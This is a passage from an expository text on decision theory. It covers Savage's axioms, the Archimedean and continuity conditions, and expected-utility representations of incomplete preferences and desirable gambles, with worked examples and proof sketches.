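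Nobody can inflict a sure loss on this person. Every exchange they accept has an expected gain of zero or more, so no finite set of exchanges can lose a fixed amount in every state. But their preferences violate the Archimedean property. Buying the ticket for 0.3 gains 0.7 if it rains and loses 0.3 if it does not, and they prefer this gamble to nothing. Its expectation is zero, however, so they prefer a certain 0.001 to any number of units of it.

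Pedersen and Alexander give an exact restatement. For a collection of bounded gambles like the one in de Finetti's theorem, a person has coherent prices exactly when their preference meets four conditions:

- It is complete and transitive.
- Adding the same gamble to both sides of a comparison, or multiplying both sides by the same positive number, does not change it.
- A gamble that pays more than another by at least some fixed positive amount in every state is better.
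- If f and g are both better than nothing, some number of units of f is better than g.

The last condition, the Archimedean one, lets us derive prices from the ranking. The other three imply that each bounded gamble f has a threshold s such that f is better than every certain amount below s and worse than every certain amount above it. If f were better than s itself, f − s would be better than nothing, so by the Archimedean condition, n units of f − s would be better than a certain 1 for some n. Then f would be better than s + 1/n, which contradicts the choice of s. A similar argument shows that f cannot be worse than s, so s is its price. The Archimedean axiom also ruled out a jump at the threshold in the proof for lotteries.

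The restriction to bounded gambles also matters, because a bounded gamble lies between two certain amounts and so cannot be infinitely good or bad compared with them. A gamble that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on could be better than every certain amount, and then it would have no real price.

The threat of a sure loss thus supports only part of de Finetti's theory. It gives a person who has prices a reason to make them additive, but no reason to have a price for everything. Without the requirement that everything have a price, a coherent and complete ranking still has an expectation, but the expectation's values may not be real numbers, as the section on infinitesimals explains.

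### Which event would you rather bet on?

Savage's theory, first published in 1954, assumes neither probabilities nor utilities. Its options are acts, which assign a consequence to each state, and the consequences can be anything a person cares about. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) write in *Savage for dummies and experts* that many consider Savage's result the crowning glory of decision theory.

Savage infers a person's beliefs from their bets. Suppose someone is about to open a brown egg and a white egg, and will receive a dollar if the one they name is good. If they name the brown egg, Savage counts it as more probable for them that the brown egg is good. In general, event B counts as more probable than event A for a person who would rather have a prize depend on B than on A. One axiom requires this preference to be the same for every prize, and another requires at least one consequence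 to be better than some other. A further axiom, often called the sure-thing principle, serves as the independence condition. It requires that a preference between two acts not depend on what they yield in states where both yield the same consequence.

These axioms make the ranking of events a qualitative probability, which means that it satisfies three conditions:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
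- If D overlaps neither B nor C, then B is at least as probable as C exactly when "B or D" is at least as probable as "C or D".
- No event is less probable than the impossible event, and the certain event is more probable than it.

Probabilities satisfy all three, but a ranking of events that satisfies them need not determine a probability. If there are only two states and one is more probable, its probability could be any number between one half and 1. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that a qualitative probability over finitely many states may not agree with any numerical probability. An Archimedean condition on the ranking of events would not rule out such cases, because they arise from how the events combine.

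### Small events

Savage closes the gap with his sixth axiom, P6:

Suppose a person prefers act h to act g, and let x be any consequence. Then the states can be divided into finitely many events such that, if either act is changed to give x throughout any one of these events, the person still prefers h to g.

Applied to bets, P6 implies that if C is more probable than B, the states can be divided into finitely many events so small that C is still more probable than "B or E" for each event E in the division. Savage defends this version, which he calls P6′, with a coin example. Suppose you would rather bet on the brown egg than on the white, and the bet on the white egg is then changed so that it also wins if n tosses of a coin produce one particular sequence of heads and tails. With a coin of your own choosing and enough tosses, you would presumably still prefer to bet on the brown egg, whichever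 sequence is named. If your probabilities for the two eggs were 0.95 and 0.94 and the coin were fair, seven tosses would be enough, because each sequence would have a probability of 1/128, or about 0.008. The coin does not have to be fair, as long as each sequence is improbable enough.

P6 also limits how good or bad a consequence can be, because x can be any consequence. Fishburn interprets P6 to mean that no consequence is infinitely desirable or infinitely undesirable. The person who keeps a certain dollar rather than accept $2 with any risk of execution therefore violates P6 too. In any finite division of the states, they must consider at least one event possible, and replacing the $2 with execution on that event makes them prefer the certain dollar.

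### From a ranking to numbers

Fishburn gives a detailed version of Savage's proof that P6′ turns a qualitative probability into a numerical one. In outline:

1. Split. Any event A that is more probable than the impossible event divides into two events that are also more probable than it. By P6′, the states divide into finitely many events that are each less probable than A. If only one of these overlapped A in more than a negligible part, it would be at least as probable as A, so at least two of them do.
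2. Halve. Divide A into B, C and a remainder D so that neither B nor C is more probable than the other combined with D. Keep moving parts of D into B and C without upsetting this balance, so that what remains of D is always less probable than what has just left it. The remainder eventually becomes less probable than any given event that is more probable than the impossible one. In the limit, A consists of two equally probable halves.
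3. Count. Repeated halving divides the whole set of states into 2ⁿ equally probable parts. For any event A, let k be the largest number of parts that together are no more probable than A. The probability of A is the limit of k/2ⁿ as n grows. An event with probability 0.3 is at least as probable as 1 part in 4, 4 in 16, 19 in 64 and 307 in 1,024.
4. Check the agreement. If A is less probable than B, P6′ provides an event E outside A, more probable than the impossible event, such that "A or E" is still less probable than B. P6′ also divides the states into some number m of events, each less probable than E, so E has a probability of at least 1/m. The probability of B is therefore higher than that of A by at least 1/m.

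Only one probability agrees with the ranking, and every event contains subevents of every smaller probability. Any lottery with finitely many outcomes therefore corresponds to some act. Fishburn shows that acts that correspond to the same lottery are equally good, and that the resulting preference among lotteries satisfies the axioms of the expected utility theorem. The theorem then yields a utility function.

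A seventh axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. It requires that if one act is better than every consequence a second act could yield, the second is not better than the first. This forces utilities to be bounded. If they were unbounded, some act would yield consequences worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and it would be better than every single consequence. The same would be true of an improved act that replaced the first of these consequences with a better one. By the seventh axiom, neither act would be better than the other, yet the improved act should be better because it has a better consequence on an event with probability one half and the same consequences elsewhere. Fishburn recalls that Savage had believed the axioms allowed unbounded utilities, and that he and Savage discovered the mistake some years after the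 book appeared.

### Two jobs in one axiom

P6 excludes infinitely small differences, which is the Archimedean job. It also forces events to be divisible without end. Neither follows from the other.

Savage's P6 rules out more than infinitely small differences. Suppose the only states are the six faces of a fair die, and a person considers them equally probable. Probabilities of one sixth represent their ranking, and no difference in it is infinitely small. They prefer a bet on 1 or 2 to a bet on 1. P6 requires this preference to remain when a small enough event is added to the second bet, but the smallest possible addition is another face, such as 3, which makes the bets equally good. This person therefore violates P6, even though a real-valued expected utility represents their preferences.

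Conversely, events can be endlessly divisible while some differences in probability are infinitely small. In one of Savage's examples, the states are the points of two line segments of length 1. The person compares events by how much of the first segment they cover, and uses the second segment only to break ties. One can divide the states into any number of equally probable events by cutting both segments into that many equal pieces and pairing them. But the whole second segment is less probable than any piece of the first that has positive length. Every finite division of the states contains an event that covers such a piece, so P6 fails.

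In another example, the person compares events by the total length they cover on both segments and breaks ties by the length on the first. Every event more probable than the impossible one then has a positive total length, but differences in probability between events of equal total length, such as the two whole segments, are infinitely small. Savage calls a ranking fine if no possible event is infinitely improbable in the way the second segment was, and tight if it has no infinitely small differences like these. More exactly, a ranking is tight if two events are equally probable whenever adding any possible event to either one makes it at least as probable as the other. He proves that P6′ holds exactly when the ranking is both fine and tight.

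Niiniluoto, in *A Note on Fine and Tight Qualitative Probabilities*, found that the original proof needed a correction. Fineness, as first defined, did not exclude rankings like that of the die, with finitely many equally probable states that do not divide further, but tightness did. Savage's second edition defines fineness more strictly, so that it excludes them too.

The coin argument makes P6's second job, supplying small events, easy to accept, because it shows how to add such events to the states of any problem, including the die's. It supports the first job, excluding infinitely small differences, only if the person's preferences are large enough for a long run of tosses to match. The mathematician Bernard Koopman held that they may not be. In Savage's version of the objection, a marksman fires at a wall, and a particular point on the bullet might strike a particular line on the wall.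 This event is possible but has probability zero, and Koopman would rank it above an impossible event. No finite number of coin tosses produces sequences that are all less probable than that. Savage replies that real bullets and walls have only dots and bands, which have a positive probability of meeting, and that how to treat the idealised point and line is a matter of taste. If so, P6 excludes infinitely small differences at least partly for convenience.

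### Lotteries as payoffs

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann showed in 1963 that the plain Archimedean axiom is enough if lotteries with known probabilities are available. Their acts, called horse lotteries, assign a lottery to each state. A horse race decides which lottery the person gets, and a roulette wheel then decides the prize. The mixture αf + (1−α)g of two acts f and g gives, in each state, the same mixture of their lotteries.

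Suppose there are finitely many states and preferences among these acts satisfy the order axioms, independence and the Archimedean axiom. Since acts can be mixed like lotteries, a linear utility function U represents the preferences. Fishburn derives the probabilities from U as follows.

1. Separate the states. Fix an act r, and for each state s let fₛ be the act that agrees with f in s and with r everywhere else. With n states, an equal mixture of the n acts fₛ is the same act as a mixture of f with weight 1/n and r with the remaining weight. Because U is linear, U(f) is therefore a sum with one term for each state, and each term is an expected utility of the lottery that f gives in that state.
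2. Compare the states. Assume that some prize is better than another, and that preferences between lotteries are the same in every state that makes any difference to the person. The terms for these states then rank lotteries identically, so by the uniqueness of linear utility they are multiples of one utility function u, up to added constants.
3. Read off the probabilities. Divide each state's multiple by the sum of all of them. The results are the state probabilities, and preferences follow the expectation of u under them.

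Suppose one bet pays $100 if a horse named Comet wins, a lottery pays $100 with a 40% chance, and each pays nothing otherwise. If someone finds the two exactly as good, their probability that Comet wins is 0.4. Without the Archimedean axiom, there might be no lottery exactly as good as the bet, just as the rain ticket had no price. The roulette wheel provides the fine scale that Savage has to find among the states themselves, so this method needs only two states and also works for the die.

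The probabilities still depend on the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, which Savage also needs. If money were worth twice as much to this person when Comet wins, the same preferences would fit a probability of 1/4.

For infinitely many states, Fishburn adds a dominance axiom: an act is at least as good as a given lottery if it yields a better lottery in every state, and at most as good if it yields a worse one in every state. The resulting probability may be concentrated on a few states or spread over infinitely many, because the axioms do not require the states to be divisible. To allow this, the theory takes the roulette wheel's probabilities as given, whereas Savage's coin argument requires only that a person find long sequences of tosses improbable.

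## Incomplete preferences: a set of expected utilities

De Finetti and Savage both assume completeness, which means that a person can rank every pair of options. Even the theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, found it "very dubious" that completeness should be treated as valid (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed the first systematic theory without it. Aumann thought that all the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

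A single expected utility ranks every pair of lotteries, so it cannot represent an incomplete preference. A set of expected utilities can, if the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when every expected utility in the set ranks the two that way. This representation still requires a continuity condition, but one other than the Archimedean axiom.

### Unanimous utilities

Suppose a graduate prefers a research post to a teaching post and a teaching post to no post. On a scale where the research post has utility 1 and no post has utility 0, they are sure that the teaching post is worth at least 0.2 and at most 0.8, but they cannot narrow the range further. Given a set U of utility functions, there are two ways to define unanimity:

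- Weak unanimity: p ≽ q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every u in U.
- Strict unanimity: p ≻ q exactly when p has a higher expected utility than q under every u in U.

The definitions differ only when some of the utilities rank p and q as equal. Under either definition, the graduate prefers a 90% chance of the research post (with no post otherwise) to the teaching post, and prefers the teaching post to a 10% chance of the research post. The graduate does not rank a 50% chance of the research post against the teaching post.

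Being unranked is different from being equally good. The graduate prefers a 51% chance of the research post to a 50% chance, yet neither is ranked against the teaching post. If the 50% chance were as good as the teaching post, the 51% chance would be better than the teaching post. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, therefore reserve "indifference" for lotteries that can replace each other in any mixture without changing which lotteries that mixture is unranked against.

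Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, mentions two interpretations of such a set. The utilities may be tastes that a person thinks they might have in future, or they may belong to different people who decide together. A couple in which one partner values the teaching post at 0.2 and the other at 0.8 has the same joint preferences as the graduate, because when both partners rank two options the same way, every utility between theirs ranks them that way too. Unanimity does not determine what to choose from unranked options, and the section on choice functions compares two rules for doing so, E-admissibility and maximality.

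### The cone of improvements

The improving arrows in Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's proof can also be used when preferences are incomplete. The arrow from q to p is the change in probabilities p − q. By independence, sums and positive multiples of improving arrows are also improving, so the improving arrows form a convex cone.

In the probability triangle, the graduate's preferences give two lines through each lottery, one with slope 4 (if the teaching post has utility 0.8) and one with slope 1/4 (if it has utility 0.2). Lotteries above both lines are better, lotteries below both are worse, and lotteries in the two wedges between the lines are unranked. A complete preference has a single line through each lottery, and its cone is a half-plane.

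The utilities can be recovered from the cone if it is closed. For any change d outside the cone, a separation theorem then gives a hyperplane through the origin (here, a line) with the cone on one side and d strictly on the other. Some linear function is zero on this hyperplane, non-negative on the cone and negative at d. This function is an expected utility that agrees with all the person's weak preferences and makes d a change for the worse. If we take one such utility for every change outside the cone, the changes in the cone are exactly those to which every utility gives a non-negative value.

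In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) proves a theorem of this kind for finitely many states and consequences, including a best and a worst consequence. A preference is represented by a closed convex set of expected utilities exactly when it is transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself), satisfies independence, and is preserved in limits, meaning that if each pₙ is at least as good as qₙ, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p is at least as good as q. Nau allows a consequence to have a different utility in each state. If the preference is also complete, the cone is a half-space and the set contains only one utility.

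*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) shows that no change in a cone's closure lowers expected utility under any utility that agrees with the cone. If the cone is not closed, its closure includes limits that the person does not regard as improvements. The search for axioms is therefore largely a search for conditions that make the cone closed.

Different sets of utilities can represent the same weak preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that two sets do so exactly when each set, together with the constant functions, generates the same closed convex cone. For example, the couple's two utilities represent the same weak preference as the graduate's whole range from 0.2 to 0.8.

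### Why the Archimedean axiom is too strong

Now suppose the graduate is sure only that the teaching post is better than no post and worse than the research post. The teaching post's utility can then be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Strict unanimity ranks the three outcomes as before. For any β strictly between 0 and 1, a lottery with a chance β of the research post and no post otherwise has expected utility β. The teaching post's utility is above β for some utility functions in the set and below β for others, so the lottery and the teaching post are unranked. Since no mixture of the best and worst outcomes is better or worse than the middle one, the Archimedean axiom fails in both directions.

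This example is by Seidenfeld and colleagues. Each utility in the set is real-valued and satisfies the axiom by itself, so nothing in the example is infinitely good or bad. But the mixture that works depends on the utility. The chance must be above 99% for a utility that assigns the teaching post 0.99 and above 99.9% for one that assigns it 0.999, and no chance short of certainty works for every utility in the set.

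With the closed range from 0.2 to 0.8, the axiom holds. A 90% chance of the research post is better than the teaching post, and a 10% chance is worse. Suitable mixtures also exist for any other three lotteries p ≻ q ≻ r. The advantage of p over q varies continuously with the teaching post's utility, so it has a positive minimum over a closed range. Mixing a small enough chance of r into p therefore gives a lottery that is still better than q under every utility in the range. Whether the plain axiom holds thus depends on whether the range includes its endpoints, which has little to do with infinite differences in value.

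Aumann had already used the weaker condition that if every mixture of p and q that gives p a positive probability is better than r, then r is not better than q. The graduate's preferences satisfy this condition with either range, but a lexicographic preference violates it. If the research post matters infinitely more than the teaching post, then any positive probability of the research post, with no post otherwise, is better than the teaching post, but the teaching post is still better than no post.

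Aumann required less than a full representation: only a single linear utility that gives the better of any two ranked lotteries the higher value. A utility of 0.5 for the teaching post does this for the graduate. But it also ranks a 60% chance of the research post above the teaching post, a comparison the graduate does not make, so the graduate's preference cannot be recovered from this utility. Two years later, Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or if the Archimedean condition is strengthened.

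### Strict preference through limits

Seidenfeld and colleagues replace the Archimedean axiom with a condition on sequences. Suppose that pₙ converges to p and qₙ converges to q, and that pₙ ≻ qₙ for every n. Then:

- If r ≻ p, then r ≻ q.
- If q ≻ r, then p ≻ r.

The condition does not require p ≻ q, because the advantage of pₙ over qₙ may shrink to zero. It requires only that p be strictly preferred to everything q is strictly preferred to, and that everything strictly preferred to p also be strictly preferred to q. Any set of bounded utilities satisfies it. Under each utility, p is worth at least as much as q in the limit, so anything worth more than p is worth more than q. This argument applies to each utility separately, so no single margin has to work for all of them, and the graduate's open range causes no difficulty.

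The condition still excludes infinite differences. Let each pₙ be a lottery that gives a 1/n chance of the research post and otherwise no post, and let every qₙ be the teaching post. Someone who cares infinitely more about the research post prefers each pₙ to qₙ. As n grows, the lotteries pₙ converge to having no post. This person prefers an even chance of the teaching post to having no post. The condition would therefore require them to prefer that even chance to the teaching post, but they do not. When a preference is complete and satisfies independence, the new condition implies the old axiom.

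Seidenfeld and colleagues work with Anscombe and Aumann's horse lotteries, for finitely many states and a countable set of prizes. They assume that strict preference is transitive, that no option is strictly preferred to itself, and that independence and the condition on limits hold. They first show that a best and a worst prize can be added without changing the existing preferences. They then complete the preference one lottery at a time. For each lottery, they find the range of mixtures of the best and worst prizes that could be ranked equal to it given the preferences so far, and choose one mixture in that range to be its equal. The resulting complete preference has an expected utility, and different choices of mixtures lead to different utilities.

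The resulting utilities form a non-empty convex set. They are exactly the bounded utilities that respect every strict preference between options whose lotteries have finitely many outcomes. Conversely, any set of bounded utilities on a common scale generates, by strict unanimity, a preference that satisfies the axioms.

A utility can fit every preference among lotteries with finitely many outcomes and still miss a preference between lotteries with infinitely many. Imagine prizes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and infinitely many judges. The first judge values prize 2 at 0.5, the second values prize 4 at 0.5, the third prize 6, and so on, and each values all other prizes at 0.25. Every judge prefers a lottery spread over all the even-numbered prizes to one spread over the odd-numbered prizes. But if two lotteries include only finitely many prizes, the judges whose favourites are not among them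 are indifferent, so neither lottery is unanimously better. A utility of 0.25 for every prize therefore contradicts none of the preferences among finite lotteries, yet it makes the two infinite lotteries equal. Seidenfeld and colleagues say that such a utility "almost agrees" with the preference. They show that some utility agrees fully if countably many of the person's preferences imply all the rest.

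### Uncertain beliefs together with uncertain tastes

The sets become less regular when both probabilities and utilities vary. Suppose two people have different probabilities and different utilities, but agree that some prize is better than another. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite their earlier theorem that the only probability-utility pairs that respect all the strict preferences these people share are their own two, with no compromise pair between them.

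An example that Nau takes from their paper has two people, two states and three prizes. Both people give the best prize a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. One gives the first state a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize a utility of 0.1; the other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The average of their expected utilities is also an expected utility, and it respects the preferences they share. It gives the first state a probability of 0.2 but values the middle prize at 0.325 in the first state and about 0.23 in the second, so it cannot be separated into one belief and one taste.

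The distinction between open and closed sets matters here too. Seidenfeld and colleagues add two strict preferences: the middle prize is better than a 10% chance of the best prize and worse than a 40% chance. These exclude both original people and leave only the averages strictly between them, so no pair of a probability and a state-independent utility remains. The preference still satisfies their basic axioms, and they represent it with utilities that are almost the same in every state. Nau's closed sets do not allow this case, because one can add the two preferences only with some positive margin, and adding both with a margin makes the preferences incoherent.

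When the utilities are fixed and only the probabilities vary, the sets are again convex and lead to the lower previsions discussed in the next section.

### How much continuity a set of utilities needs

Mixture continuity is the natural condition for weak unanimity. McCarthy and colleagues note that it is necessary. If αp + (1−α)q is at least as good as r for values of α arbitrarily close to zero, then q is worth at least as much as r under each utility in the set.

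Whether mixture continuity is sufficient for a set of expected utilities depends on the dimension of the set of lotteries. The set of lotteries over n + 1 outcomes has dimension n. If each lottery has finitely many outcomes, the dimension is countable when the outcomes come from a countably infinite set and uncountable when they come from an uncountable set. McCarthy and colleagues prove that if the dimension is countable, every transitive and reflexive preference that satisfies independence and mixture continuity has a set of expected utilities. If the dimension is uncountable, some such preferences have none.

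Their counterexample adapts a construction by the mathematician Victor Klee. Suppose there are uncountably many goods and some further change d. For any finite number n of these goods, a person regards d together with 1/n² units of each as an improvement. The person accepts only what independence derives from these judgements, so they do not regard d alone as an improvement. The added goods total 1/n units, which approaches zero only as they are spread over more and more goods. Mixture continuity concerns limits along straight lines, and no straight line of improvements leads to d.

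Every utility that agrees with this person's judgements must nevertheless give d a value of at least zero. A unit of each good has a real-valued utility, and there are uncountably many goods, so infinitely many of them have a utility below some common bound N. Any n of these add at most N/n, so the utility of d is at least −N/n for every n, and therefore at least zero. The argument fails with countably many goods. For example, a utility can assign 1 to a unit of the first good, 2 to the second, 3 to the third and so on, and −1/2 to d. Any n goods then add more than 1/2, so this utility agrees with all the person's judgements although it gives d a negative value.

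#### Archimedean classes and countable domination

McCarthy and colleagues repair the result by limiting how many different orders of magnitude a preference can contain. Let x ≽ y and s ≽ t. The first pair dominates the second if, for some α strictly between 0 and 1,

αx + (1−α)t ≽ αy + (1−α)s.

The pair (x, y) dominates the pair (s, t) if the step up from t to s is at most finitely many times as large as the step up from y to x. Two pairs belong to the same Archimedean class if each dominates the other. For a preference that satisfies independence, the Archimedean axiom means that every strictly ranked pair dominates every ranked pair, so there are at most two classes, one for indifference and one for all strict preferences.

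Under weak unanimity, the couple's steps fall into four classes, according to whether they benefit neither partner, only the first, only the second, or both. Moving from the teaching post to an 80% chance of the research post benefits the partner who values teaching at 0.2 and leaves the other exactly as well off. No multiple of this step outweighs the step from no post to the research post, which benefits both partners. But some multiple of the step from no post to the research post outweighs any other step.

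The new axiom, countable domination, requires a countable set of ranked pairs that contains, for every ranked pair, at least one that dominates it. For the couple, one pair is enough. Together with mixture continuity, the axiom guarantees a set of expected utilities in any dimension. To find a utility that rejects a given change outside the cone, one first applies the theorem for countable dimension to the space spanned by that change and the countably many dominating steps. Because those steps dominate all the others, the resulting utility extends to the whole space without contradicting any preference.

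Countable domination is much weaker than the Archimedean axiom, but a set of utilities can represent a preference that violates it. For example, someone might consider one infinite sequence of numbers at least as good as another exactly when no entry in the first is lower than the corresponding entry in the second. A set of utilities, one for each entry, represents this preference. But countable domination fails, because for any countable list of improvements, one can construct another that grows faster along the sequence than every multiple of every improvement on the list.

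#### Closed preferences

Another solution is to strengthen the continuity assumption. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok do this for all probability distributions over a compact metric space, such as an interval of sums of money. They assume that the preference is closed, meaning that whenever pairs of ranked lotteries converge, in the usual sense for probability distributions, their limits are ranked in the same way. Together with independence, this assumption yields a set of continuous utility functions. They asked whether a weaker assumption would suffice, and the counterexample above shows that mixture continuity does not.

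McCarthy and colleagues also consider closedness in the weakest topology that makes every linear function continuous, which is defined for any set of lotteries. Every preference represented by a set of expected utilities is closed in that topology. They leave open whether every closed preference that satisfies independence can be represented this way.

Leonetti answers a related question, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had posed about lotteries with finitely many outcomes each. If the set of all outcomes is countable, every preference that satisfies independence and preserves the limits of all convergent sequences can be represented by a set of expected utilities. For every uncountable set of outcomes, some preference meets the same conditions but has no such representation. These counterexamples don't settle the question of McCarthy and colleagues because they need not be closed preferences.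 In infinite dimensions, a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences without being closed. The question of McCarthy and colleagues still appears to be open.

### Two continuity conditions that force completeness

The Archimedean axiom and mixture continuity are interchangeable for complete preferences that satisfy independence, but they are often incompatible for incomplete preferences. For example, the couple's utilities for the teaching post are 0.2 and 0.8, so an 80% chance of the research post is better than the teaching post for one partner and exactly as good for the other.

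Under weak unanimity, the 80% chance is at least as good as the teaching post but not vice versa, so the couple strictly prefers the 80% chance. They also prefer the teaching post to no post. But the second partner objects if they mix any amount of "no post" into the 80% chance, so no mixture of the two is better than the teaching post, and the Archimedean axiom fails. Mixture continuity holds, as it always does under weak unanimity.

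Under strict unanimity, the couple does not prefer the 80% chance, because the second partner is indifferent. The Archimedean axiom now holds, since there are only two utilities and the smaller of two positive advantages is positive. But mixture continuity fails if weak preference means "strictly preferred or indifferent", because every chance above 80% is better than the teaching post, while a chance of exactly 80% is unranked against it.

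No other definition would satisfy both mixture continuity and the Archimedean axiom while leaving pairs unranked. Suppose that every lottery lies between a best outcome b and a worst outcome w, with b ≻ w, and take any lottery q strictly between them. By mixture continuity, there is a smallest chance of b at which a mixture of b and w is at least as good as q. If that mixture were strictly better than q, then by the Archimedean axiom some mixture with a smaller chance of b would also be better than q, which is a contradiction. So the mixture is exactly as good as q. Every lottery is therefore as good as some mixture of b and w, and independence ranks all of those mixtures, so every pair of lotteries is ranked.

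Without a best and a worst outcome, an incomplete preference can satisfy independence, mixture continuity and the plain Archimedean axiom. Suppose an applicant prefers the research post to no post but cannot compare the teaching post with either. They rank two lotteries only if both give the teaching post the same probability, and then prefer the one with the higher chance of the research post. This incomplete preference satisfies all three conditions. The Archimedean axiom holds because it applies only to chains p ≻ q ≻ r, and in any such chain all three lotteries give the teaching post the same probability.

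Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, closes this gap with a stronger Archimedean condition: if p ≻ q, then for every lottery r, ranked or not, some mixture of p and r is better than q. The theorem concerns lotteries over finitely many outcomes and a transitive, reflexive preference that satisfies independence and ranks at least one pair strictly. If such a preference satisfies any two of mixture continuity, the stronger Archimedean condition and completeness, it satisfies the third. Dubra derives the hardest part, that the two continuity conditions imply completeness, from a 1971 theorem by David Schmeidler about preferences on connected spaces. A direct argument is short:

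1. Let p ≻ q, and suppose that r is unranked against q. By mixture continuity, there is a smallest α at which s = αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as q. If s were better than q, the Archimedean condition would allow a little more of r to be mixed in, and α would not be the smallest. So s ∼ q.
2. Since p ≻ q, independence makes s better than αq + (1−α)r. Then q is also better than αq + (1−α)r, and by independence q ≻ r. This contradicts the assumption that q and r are unranked. Any lottery that has something better than it is therefore ranked against every lottery.
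3. Take any two lotteries q and r, and some pair a ≻ b. By independence, ½q + ½a is better than ½q + ½b, so step 2 ranks ½q + ½b against ½r + ½b. Independence then ranks q against r in the same way.

Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, show that completeness follows without assuming independence or full transitivity. They assume that the preference is reflexive and ranks at least one pair strictly, that indifference is transitive, and that any option better than one of two indifferent options is better than the other, and likewise for worse. Their Archimedean condition is weaker than Dubra's because it concerns only unranked options. If p ≻ q, then p remains better than q when mixed with a suitable amount of any option unranked against q, and q remains worse than p when mixed with a suitable amount of any option unranked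 against p. Together with mixture continuity, these assumptions imply that the preference is complete and transitive.

The result is awkward for anyone who regards continuity as a technicality, because a theory of incomplete preferences of this kind has to give up one of the two conditions, which Aumann considered "equally plausible". Galaabaatar and colleagues describe what follows from each choice. If the theory keeps mixture continuity, some strict preference is fragile, meaning that arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities leave the two options unranked. If it keeps the Archimedean condition, then under a mild further assumption some unranked pair is flimsy, meaning that arbitrarily small changes make it ranked. For the couple, the teaching post and the 80% chance are a fragile pair under weak unanimity and a flimsy pair under strict unanimity.

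The conflict depends on deriving one relation from the other. The couple could instead use weak unanimity to define "at least as good" and strict unanimity to define "better". The first relation then satisfies mixture continuity, the second satisfies the Archimedean axiom, and many pairs remain unranked. But the couple would have to accept that the 80% chance is not better than the teaching post, even though it is at least as good as the teaching post and the teaching post is not at least as good as it. For two people this is reasonable, since "better" means better for both. For one person with unsettled tastes it is harder to justify, because the 80% chance may turn out to be better and cannot turn out to be worse, which seems to be a reason to prefer it. Galaabaatar and colleagues acknowledge that many theories that keep the Archimedean condition take strict preference as basic, so their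 result about flimsy pairs does not directly apply to those theories.

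## Desirable gambles: from a cone of acceptable bets to a set of linear previsions

The theory of desirable gambles takes strict preference as basic. A person says only whether a given gamble is strictly better than nothing. They need not price every gamble, as de Finetti required, or rank every pair. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) traces the idea to Cedric Smith, who suggested in 1961 that de Finetti's approach could allow for imprecisely specified probabilities. Peter Williams supplied axioms in 1975, and Peter Walley built an influential theory of imprecise probability on them.

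Payoffs are again in units of utility, so at first only the person's beliefs remain to be determined. The answers also determine preferences between gambles. Exchanging g for f changes the person's payoff by f − g, so they prefer f to g exactly when f − g is desirable.

### The axioms and the small payment

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, calls a set of desirable gambles coherent if it meets three conditions:

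- The zero gamble is not desirable.
- A gamble that pays at least some fixed positive amount in every state is desirable.
- If f and g are desirable, so is λf + μg, where λ and μ are non-negative and not both zero.

The desirable gambles therefore form a convex cone, like the improving arrows of the previous section. A gamble f that loses at least a fixed amount in every state cannot be desirable. Its opposite −f is desirable by the second condition, so if f were desirable, their sum, zero, would be too.

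A coherent person can want neither f nor −f. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4, inclusive, and finds a gamble desirable when its expectation is positive for every probability in this range. A bet that pays 3 if it rains and loses 1 if it does not has an expectation that ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, so they want neither the bet nor its negative. The smallest coherent set, which contains only the gambles of the second condition, suits someone with no opinion about the state.

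The Archimedean condition is that a desirable gamble can always bear a small fixed payment:

If f is desirable, then f − ε is desirable for some number ε > 0.

This is equivalent to Pedersen and Alexander's condition that, for any desirable f and g, some number of units of f is better than g. If f − ε is desirable and n is large enough that nε exceeds the best payoff of g by some margin, then nf − g is desirable because it is the sum of the desirable gambles n(f − ε) and nε − g. Conversely, if n units of f are better than a sure payoff of 1, then f − 1/n is desirable.

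De Bock introduces the Archimedean condition by defining a gamble as strictly desirable if it remains desirable after some fixed positive payment. The strictly desirable gambles in any coherent set also form a coherent set. This set satisfies the Archimedean condition, because a gamble that is desirable after a payment of ε is still strictly desirable after a payment of ε/2. One can therefore read the condition as a demand on preferences, or merely as a decision to record only preferences worth some fixed amount to the person.

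### From the cone to the previsions

Four steps lead from an Archimedean set of desirable gambles to a set of linear previsions.

1. Find the buying prices. If f − μ is desirable, the person is willing to pay μ for f, and also any smaller amount. Let L(f) be the supremum of these prices. It lies between the worst and the best payoff of f. This number is the lower prevision of f.
2. Derive its properties. L(f) is never below the worst payoff, and L(λf) = λL(f) for every positive λ. Someone willing to pay μ for f and ν for g is willing to pay μ + ν for both, so L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).
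3. Recover the desirable gambles. If f is desirable, so is f − ε for some positive ε, and L(f) is at least ε. Conversely, if L(f) is positive, the person would pay a positive price for f, so f is desirable. The desirable gambles are therefore exactly those with L(f) > 0. Only this step uses the Archimedean condition.
4. Find the linear previsions. Let M be the set of all linear previsions P with P(g) ≥ L(g) for every gamble g. No member of M values f below L(f), and some member values it at exactly L(f). To construct one, set P(f) = L(f) and add the other gambles one at a time. The value of a new gamble g must be at least L(h + g) − P(h) and at most P(k) − L(k − g), for all gambles h and k that already have values. Such a number exists because L(h + g) + L(k − g) ≤ L(h + k) ≤ P(h) + P(k).

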